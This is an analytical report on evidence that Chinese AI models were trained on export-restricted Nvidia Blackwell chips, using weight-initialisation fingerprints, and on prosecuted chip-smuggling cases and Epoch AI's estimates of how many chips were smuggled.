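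Elsewhere in the model, training has moved the numbers, but they may still bear a faint resemblance to where they started. The resemblance is measurable if there are enough of them. If the surviving correlation is $r$ across $n$ numbers, it stands out from chance by about

$$z = r\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations. A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible in a single row of 7,168 numbers, where it comes to less than one standard deviation. Over 25 million numbers it would come to 50.

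### Six trillion comparisons

DePue's search covered about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. With that many attempts, some wrong combinations will match quite well by luck, so the threshold for a convincing match must be much higher than for a single test. If the scores of wrong combinations follow a normal curve, the expected number of false matches is six trillion times the probability, under that curve, that one wrong combination scores above the threshold.

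| Match, in standard deviations | Chance for one wrong combination | Expected false matches in six trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 million |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8 |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.004 |

A threshold of five standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery in physics, would produce more than a million false matches in this search. At eight, the chance of even one false match in the whole search is under 1%. Unemployment Labs reports that the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, and that its weakest individual test reaches 20.

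Those figures rest on a statistical model that treats weights as independent random numbers, which they may not be. DePue therefore held some weights back from the search and tested the recovered settings on them afterwards. That test is cleaner because it involves one combination, not six trillion. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue also found that changing the seed by one broke the matches.

### Tests on real chips

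The most convincing evidence comes from running ordinary PyTorch on physical GPUs and comparing the output with the published files. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the company's two V4 models of April 2026, turned out to share a seed. This made them a good pair for testing, because the seed could not explain any difference in layout.

An H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in DeepSeek-V3, equivalent to eight full rows, but a B300 could not. This is consistent with DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained V3 on H800s, a variant of the H100.

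For V4-Flash, the result was the reverse. A B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* reports that 16 of the other 24 rows were highly correlated with the B300's output and that training had partly changed the remaining eight. Each row contains thousands of numbers, so even one exact match is very unlikely to be luck. A B200 would have produced the same layout, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek had B300s specifically.

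DePue also rented a GB200 to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. The chip reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested, though Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese account, describes this as a very high correlation rather than a bit-for-bit match. The other four models have no comparable published test on a physical Blackwell chip, so conclusions about them depend more on the statistics.

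The method's results also matched the developers' own statements for all 24 models whose training hardware was public. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which gave the reading of 152 units expected for a GB200. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. And if most of the 24 models were trained on Hopper chips, the test is weaker evidence of how well the method recognises Blackwell.

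### Who has checked the result

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he has not named, independently checked the findings. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so outside readers would have more confidence in a check by a named university group.

Accounts of what he has released differ. Kasanmascheff reports that reviewers can get the scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs on request, while Soha describes a public code repository. Soha's account cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found data in the repository for five sets of weights, but none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

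The central test should be cheap to repeat because the V4-Flash weights are public. Once someone has the seed and the scripts, checking the exact rows would take a few hours on a rented B300 and a rented H100. Until an independent group does that, the V4-Flash result is strong evidence from a single laboratory, though it is still easier to check than any other evidence of Blackwell use at DeepSeek.

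### AMD chips as an alternative

DePue found one other way to produce the Blackwell layouts, which was to run an AMD MI300X with only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units active.

For V4-Flash, he could tell the manufacturers apart because Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently. The two gave different results for 377 of the surviving values. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

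AMD chips remain a possibility for the other five models. DePue thinks this is very unlikely, because every machine that created the starting values would have needed the same unusual setting. His argument is strong for MiniMax-M3, whose weights point to a chip with 148 units. It is a little weaker for the four models whose weights point to 152, because that is half of the MI300X's 304 units and operators can divide the chip into equal parts. Tom's Hardware sees little reason for anyone to run the cards that way.

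The AMD alternative would change which brand of chip an investigator should look for, but a shipment to China would still have needed a licence, because exports of the MI300X to China are also restricted.

### From starting values to training

A match shows what hardware generated the starting values. Generating them takes very little time compared with training, and a company could do it on one cluster and then move the model to another.

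A company planning to train on Hopper would usually have no reason to generate the model's initial random weights on Blackwell. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so each machine in a cluster commonly generates its own share of the weights when the training job starts, and the company could easily do this on Hopper. The most likely exception is a company that starts a model on a small Blackwell cluster used for experiments, then moves it to Hopper when the experiment goes well.

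DeepSeek might also have moved to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), which covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on that platform, notes many reports of DeepSeek training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the company has not disclosed this. Epoch AI guessed from the job adverts that Chinese companies rarely train large models on domestic chips. A company that did so would have little use for Blackwell at the start, so Blackwell training better explains the V4 results.

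Ordinary processors (CPUs) are unlikely to cause false Blackwell readings, because PyTorch generates random numbers on them without dividing the work by a GPU's thread count. A model whose initial weights were generated on a CPU would therefore show no GPU pattern. DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other chips. A missing pattern may therefore mean different hardware or just a different way of generating the initial weights.

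A newer model can also inherit the pattern of an older one. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may not come from six separate training runs. Such inheritance is plausible because recognisable features of a model's weights can survive extensive further training. *AWM* (2025) describes a different fingerprint, used to tell whether one model descends from another, which still worked after further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

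Inherited weights may also hide Blackwell use. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of older Hopper-era weights, with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Without that part, the model would have looked as if it came entirely from Hopper chips, however much Blackwell time went into it. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) says that most of the models came from such a mixture, but the report describes only this one.

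For the same reason, the report's finding that "Not every Chinese AI lab has switched to Blackwell" is weaker than its positive results. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper. This doesn't clear Alibaba of the reported suspicion that it received smuggled chips through Thailand, because it could have used those chips for later training or to run models for customers.

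The method also requires published weights. For models available only through an online service, *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* proposes identifying the type of GPU from the model's answers to chosen inputs. This would identify the hardware running the model now, which may differ from the hardware used to train it.

### Estimating the number of GPUs

The weights don't record how many GPUs took part. Unemployment Labs estimates the number from the size of each model and the amount of training data, assuming that the hardware that started the model also trained it. The total number of operations is roughly

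$$6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

where active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. Dividing this by 35% of a chip's rated speed gives the chip time needed.

DeepSeek-V3 provides a useful check on estimates of chip time based on a model's size and training data. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% of peak 16-bit speed, H800s would need about 2.6 million GPU-hours to perform them. DeepSeek reported using 2.78 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025).

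| Model | Released in 2026 | Compatible chips | Estimated GPUs | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | B200, B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | GB200, GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | B200, B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July | GB200, GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | GB200, GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
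| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | GB200, GB300 | No separate estimate | |

The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 GPUs. Some press accounts give higher numbers, probably from a different version of the report. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, for example, gives 4,500 GPUs for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 in total. The cost figures also differ. The report's page puts the largest clusters at $150 million to $200 million each, while Financial Express puts them at $200 million to $300 million.

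The researchers say they are not confident in these totals, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). The highest estimate for V4-Flash is 18 times the lowest, because a cluster half the size can do the same work in twice the time. Adding the totals together could also count the same machines twice, since DeepSeek or Moonshot may have used one cluster for several jobs.

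### From Blackwell to smuggling

The model file doesn't show who owned the GPUs or which country they were in. Its numbers would be identical whether a company in Beijing trained the model on smuggled servers there or on rented ones in Malaysia, where Nvidia can sell Blackwell chips (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*).

Rental could easily have supplied clusters of the estimated size. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech arranged to use 32 racks in Jakarta that hold about 2,300 Blackwell chips, roughly what DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 would have needed. Tom's Hardware describes the deal as a "cloud loophole". Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of a much larger installation in Malaysia, with about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use.

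The type of chip is weak evidence of the route. GB200s and GB300s usually come in 72-GPU racks, so a reading of 152 units fits offshore rental somewhat better than a chain of small brokers, though a GB300 rack has appeared in Shanghai loan papers. A reading of 148 units fits either route, since cloud companies also rent out eight-GPU servers. One of DeepSeek's two V4 models has a reading of 152 and the other has 148, so the company probably had access to at least two different systems.

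Whether rental was lawful depends on when it happened. Tom's Hardware wrote in mid-November that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell hardware abroad. The US rule on remote access took effect a few days later. Even the 500 GPUs at the low end of the best estimate for MiniMax-M3 would total 18 million TPP if they were B200s, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. All six models came out before the rule took effect, but BIS maintains that some earlier exports for Chinese remote users also needed licences.

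If the companies bought chips instead of renting them, they would have needed a licence under the headquarters test, even for a data centre outside China, and nobody has reported such a licence. But big Chinese technology companies often keep Nvidia hardware off their own books because they fear US sanctions, according to Reuters. A search of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's accounts for servers might therefore find nothing, wherever the machines are. Rental contracts and the accounts of smaller computing companies would be better places to look.

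Kratsios alleges that Moonshot both bought servers and used others remotely. The reading of 152 units in Kimi K3 matches what a GB300 would produce, which makes the hardware part of his claim more credible. It can't show whether Moonshot trained the model on servers it had acquired or on the machines in Thailand.

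## What prosecuted cases show about the methods

American criminal cases are a useful check on open-source work because investigators can seize phones, read bank records and send undercover agents into warehouses. Once prosecutors have described how a scheme ran, researchers can ask which parts an outsider could have seen at the time. Most of these cases have not reached a verdict, so much of what follows is allegation.

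### Supermicro and OBON

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company, which prosecutors call Company-1, is reportedly OBON, the Bangkok company whose purchases would have needed a large share of Thailand's AI data-centre power.

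Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Some press accounts, such as ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

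The true amount is probably in between. At $250,000 to $350,000 each, $510 million would buy roughly 1,500 to 2,000 servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged "thousands" of dummy servers to stand in for machines that had already left, which suggests more than $510 million worth was missing.

### The dummy servers

The dummies were non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. The defendants allegedly set them up in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, then used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the dummies and their boxes.

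One of Supermicro's auditors saw the dummies only in photos and videos, which Sun sent while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, according to the indictment as quoted by KEYT.

Supermicro's compliance staff had noticed the growth in Company-1's orders, put holds on shipments and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

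The auditors relied on photographs, cartons, serial labels and leases, the same kinds of evidence that open-source investigators use. A picture of a thousand boxed servers with genuine labels is weak evidence that a thousand servers are there. It would be much harder to fake a test in which the inspector picks machines at random, switches them on and compares the serial number stored inside with the one on the label. The same caution applies to Megaspeed's warehouses because Nvidia has not said whether its inspectors turned anything on, although nobody has alleged that the warehouses held dummies.

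### Pleas, denials and earlier traces

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

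Liaw still denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Alibaba denies reports that it received the servers. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November. The court has reportedly moved it to March 2027, though the only account of the delay is *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

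Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who has left the board.

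Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't settle Liaw's part in it or how many servers reached China.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the investigation began. There were public warning signs about Supermicro, but they were too general to lead anyone to a start-up in Bangkok. In 2024 Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that profits when a company's shares fall, accused Supermicro of extensive sanctions evasion, which Supermicro denied, according to The Stack. The company had also broken export rules before (Fortune, 2026).

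Supermicro could see much more than an outsider could. Company-1 became one of its largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to ServerNews. Listed American companies have to disclose only customers that account for at least a tenth of revenue, and $99.7 million is far below that share of Supermicro's revenue. An outsider could have compared OBON's purchases with its electricity supply only after learning what it had bought.

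The Financial Times' estimate that $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in about three months of 2025 looks more plausible in light of this case. Prosecutors later described $510 million worth of servers leaving through one intermediary in a few weeks that spring. The newspaper's estimate may include some of the same servers, although nobody has shown that.

Trade records were less effective. The 50 shipments C4ADS found over three years were worth $13.4 million, while the alleged diversion in those few weeks was worth 38 times as much.

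### Operation Gatekeeper

In Operation Gatekeeper, US authorities investigated a network that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States through straw buyers, who purchase goods in their own name for a hidden customer. One straw buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty with his Texas company, Hao Global, on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

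Only about a third of the $160 million seems to have reached China. Hsu paid about $53 million for chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth got there, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Counting the full $160 million would therefore probably overstate how much was smuggled.

Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years when it started buying. It used a fake address and a vacant office suite. Hsu's first purchase, for $10.8 million, matches the earlier-described Lenovo sale of 60 baseboards in both price and month. He flew to North Carolina to inspect the goods, then had them shipped to Singapore as "Computer Servers".

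More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) contains the best account of how agents worked, a sworn statement by a Commerce Department investigator. The statement supports the charges against Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company and whose workers allegedly relabelled the chips.

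On 10 May 2025 a representative of a logistics firm told agents about pallets of Nvidia goods at a warehouse in New Jersey. Two days later an undercover agent went there and watched two men cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN". When the agent asked why, one of them said it was for "export purposes". New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

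Agents removed the goods, and the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return but wanted an inspection first. Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, who arrived with a list of what should be there, including 91 H200 baseboards (728 chips). The whole consignment was worth about $30 million. The $1 million arrived after the inspection. Agents detained the trucks that came the next day to collect the goods.

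Meanwhile, an employee of Yuan's company was giving the agents photographs, which showed another batch, of 85 A100s, in the company's office. Agents followed the chips to a warehouse that normally handled only imports. The boxes there were labeled "Contactor controllers", and the paperwork named a German buyer. Within days, the destination had changed to Taiwan.

### What an outsider could have seen

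Some of the checks Fox describes were open-source. An online search found no company or brand called Sandkyan. Financial records linked the Hong Kong logistics company behind the orders to a technology company in Shenzhen. The Colorado address of one supposed exporter was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the exporter.

But agents learned most of these names from warehouse visits, shipping papers and the government's export database, which outsiders cannot search. The database showed that a New York shipper had been sending "adapter" goods to an air-freight facility near Toronto since March 2025. The shipper had declared that the goods needed no licence and had left the export classification field blank.

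The group chats that agents obtained show how easily a smuggler can create public evidence. After the seizure, members of the network discussed presenting another Colorado company as the buyer. A document in the chat described that company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested "building a simple company website". An investigator who finds a buyer's website should therefore check when the domain was registered and whether web archives hold older copies, because a site that appeared a week after a seizure is more suspicious than having no site.

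Fox doesn't explain how the inquiry started. It can't have begun with the warehouse tip in May, because agents had already stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Fox also says his account doesn't include everything he or others know.

### Three shorter cases

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, has pleaded not guilty to smuggling servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore.

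The most detailed example in the indictment concerns 27 H100 servers that cost about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, a route that needed no licence, so an outsider with only that list would have seen a lawful shipment. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

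Bank records also showed that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. 2CRSi, a supplier, may also have helped start the inquiry, if Lui was the customer it had reported to the authorities.

Taiwan indicted nine people in late summer 2026 over illegal exports of B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Supermicro said in June that Taiwanese authorities had detained four people who worked for it. It also said its cooperation had led to the seizure of 50 servers obtained by fraud after a sale to an authorised reseller. It is unclear whether those servers contained the B300s in the indictment, and little else is public about how the case began.

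The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English is unusual because no servers seem to have moved. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and certified that they were not going to China. The chips in 600 of the servers needed a licence for export to China. He paid more than $20 million in January 2024.

Then he asked the supplier to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about the compliance review, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The supplier saw that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. The order fell through, and so did one for another 500 servers a few months later.

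Text messages provide the evidence of intent. When Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him to remove the reference to China. "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against us," he wrote. Prosecutors charged all three men in March 2026.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Visible in public beforehand | Visible only to the supplier | Visible only through messages, searches, informants or official records |
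| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | Supermicro servers on sale in China; general allegations about the company | Company-1's fast-growing orders, leases and end-user papers | Chats about destinations in China; footage of the label swapping |
| Gatekeeper | A dormant company at a vacant suite; no sign of a Sandkyan brand | Large orders from an unknown buyer | The relabelling, the payments from China and the false export filings |
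| Lui | Earthmade's listing as a partner on 2CRSi's website | Purchase orders and end-user papers | Bank records; the email about 27 servers |
| Taiwan | None reported | Possibly the resale of 50 servers | Questioning of staff; few details published |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | No shipment to find | A Chinese company in the emails; an end user that the chipmaker could not verify | Group chats |

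The supplier often had the best chance of noticing a diversion early. Ordinary checks seem to have stopped both of the Thai orders that English placed. At Supermicro, similar checks found warning signs, but senior people at the company allegedly overrode them. A supplier can check the same things as an open-source investigator, such as whether the buyer has a real office and a data hall, and it already knows the buyer's name and the size of the order.

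The public traces look more useful in hindsight than they would have been at the time. Hao Global's empty suite is damning now, but many dormant companies have questionable addresses, and almost none of them buy AI chips. Such a trace can support suspicion of a buyer already identified by other means, but it would rarely have led an investigator to that buyer.

The last column probably makes private evidence look more necessary than it is. To convict someone of an export crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person acted knowingly, and messages are the obvious evidence. An investigator who only wants to know whether a server is in Shenzhen doesn't need to prove intent.

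Public evidence may also have played a larger part than the cases suggest. The announcements on Supermicro, Gatekeeper and the Thai orders don't mention any newspaper or think-tank report as the starting point. But prosecutors don't have to explain in these announcements what prompted an investigation, and they often have reason to protect a source.

Prosecuted cases are also an unrepresentative sample of smuggling. American prosecutors mostly charge people they can arrest. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes another case, in which all four defendants lived in the United States. A network that buys from a distributor in Malaysia and has nobody in America is less likely to appear in court, however large it is. Careless smugglers are probably overrepresented too. Charges can also take years. Lui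 was arrested about two years after the last shipments in the indictment, so the lack of charges over a 2026 shipment is almost no evidence that it was lawful.

Open-source investigators have found information that barely appears in these cases. The prosecutions mostly trace servers out of the United States or Southeast Asia, and their public records contain little about who ended up using them. The Shanghai loan papers place particular servers in China but mostly don't show who first bought them. Liaw's trial could help connect the two sets of records. If prosecutors enter lists of Company-1's serial numbers into evidence and the court makes them public, anyone could compare them with the Supermicro servers in the loan papers.

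## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled

Court cases and newspaper investigations cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so any total has to include a guess about the rest. Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate in April 2026, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the world's. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

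Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one starting from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from the market for those chips inside China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the interval.

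### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that computing power comes from two companies. The Supermicro servers allegedly diverted through OBON account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000. To turn the list into a total, Epoch discounts it and then scales it up:

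$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{listed allegations} \times \text{share that is true and reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

The discounts are large. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also takes about 20% off everything for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range and counting the smaller cases in full gives:

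$$(106{,}000 + 55{,}000 + 30{,}000) \times 0.8 \approx 153{,}000$$

The result then depends on the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every listed chip reached China | Total after the discounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a median of about 25% in both. This section uses 80% as the upper limit because Epoch repeats it in its conclusion. In its full simulation, Epoch estimates the diversion total at about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate is a little below the 25% row.

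Epoch chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that the rate for smuggling should be fairly high because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Open records certainly reveal a smaller share of smuggling. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data were equivalent to about 600 H100s, less than 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate.

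Dividing by 25% also multiplies any error in the list of allegations by four. The estimate of 610,000 chips would fall to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them did. This one unresolved case can move the estimate by about 360,000 chips, more than the whole list of allegations adds up to.

A single detection rate is probably too simple, because a company that buys billions of dollars of servers is easier to notice than a broker who sells a few dozen. If investigators have found 60% of the smuggling by companies on the scale of OBON and Megaspeed but only 10% of the rest, the total would be about 455,000, which is lower than 610,000 but well within Epoch's interval.

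The case against Greg Lui, which became public after Epoch's estimate, would add about 8,500 chips to Epoch's list if all $300 million of hardware cost as much per chip as the 27 H100 servers described in his indictment. Adding those chips to the estimate of 660,000 would be wrong, though, because the model already allows for undiscovered cases. New cases should raise the estimate only if they turn up faster than the assumed detection rate implies.

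### Multiplying sellers by sales

Epoch's other calculation builds on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{number of sellers} \times \text{chips per seller}}{\text{share of smuggling that goes through sellers}}$$

The Wall Street Journal's 2024 survey found about 70 sellers. Grunewald and Fist assumed the real number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. Epoch kept that range for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on seller numbers. It assumed that each seller sold between about 204 and 12,000 chips per year. It also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips (range 57% to 96%) pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and that end users arrange the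 rest themselves.

The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller. That comes to 118,000 chips for 2024, or 144,000 after dividing by 82%.

The upper tail is long because the estimate multiplies uncertain numbers together. Thirty-eight sellers with 204 chips each would sell about 8,000 chips, while 150 sellers with 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million. The low extreme is 110,000 chips below the middle estimate, and the high extreme is almost 1.7 million above it. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires two inputs to be extreme at once. Epoch also assumes that sellers' volumes partly rise and fall together, so low volumes at some sellers don't fully offset high volumes at others.

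A few very large sellers extend the upper tail further. For April to July 2025, after the H20 ban, Epoch allowed for sellers that each moved 40,000 chips a year. Gate of the Era reportedly sold roughly 6,500 B200s in a little over two months, which is close to that rate.

The weakest input is the volume per seller. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, but their model uses that figure as the bottom of the range. If it were the typical volume, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist used higher volumes partly because there were reports of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. But they also acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and that the model focuses on ways smuggling could succeed. Much of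 the estimate depends on a judgement about how unusual those large deals were.

Grunewald and Fist also counted adverts on three Chinese websites, finding 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. Multiplying the number of listings by these averages gives nearly 100,000 GPUs. But the stock figures came from only one of the websites, and several middlemen may have been advertising the same servers. Grunewald and Fist sensibly treat the adverts mainly as evidence that a market exists.

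For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch's resale calculation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two calculations

Epoch combines the calculations by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion side. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite that weighting. Epoch explains that averaging skewed distributions pushes the median up.

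For example, suppose each of the two calculations could give only 200,000, 500,000 or 1.25 million, with equal probability. Both medians are 500,000. But there are nine possible pairs of results, and the median of their averages is 725,000, because a high result raises the average more than a low result reduces it.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The low end of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either calculation. That would be justified if the errors in the two calculations were unrelated, because they would partly cancel out. If Epoch had picked one calculation at random for each draw, the median would have been around 600,000 and the interval roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Epoch says it is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but even its combined interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

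The two calculations share some evidence. Five sellers and brokers appear on both of Epoch's lists, though they account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. A bigger overlap may come from the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times, which Epoch counts as resale evidence but which may include servers from the OBON case. Epoch also uses the diversion cases, which all involved middlemen, to help justify its assumption that most chips pass through sellers. If reporters have exaggerated the trade, both calculations will be too high, so the similarity of 530,000 and 700,000 is only modest support for either.

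### The earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In October 2023, they had given even odds that the number would exceed 12,500 if there was a concerted smuggling effort. The 2024 press investigations account for much of the change.

Besides small sellers, their model includes a route in which one to ten cloud companies in Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sending on at least 40% of them. They estimated only about a 20% chance that this was a major route in 2024. That probability now looks too low, because the allegations about OBON are close to what they described.

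ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added a simulation for 2025. Epoch dates the article to April 2025, which must be a mistake because it discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026. The comparison below uses Epoch's figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
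| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
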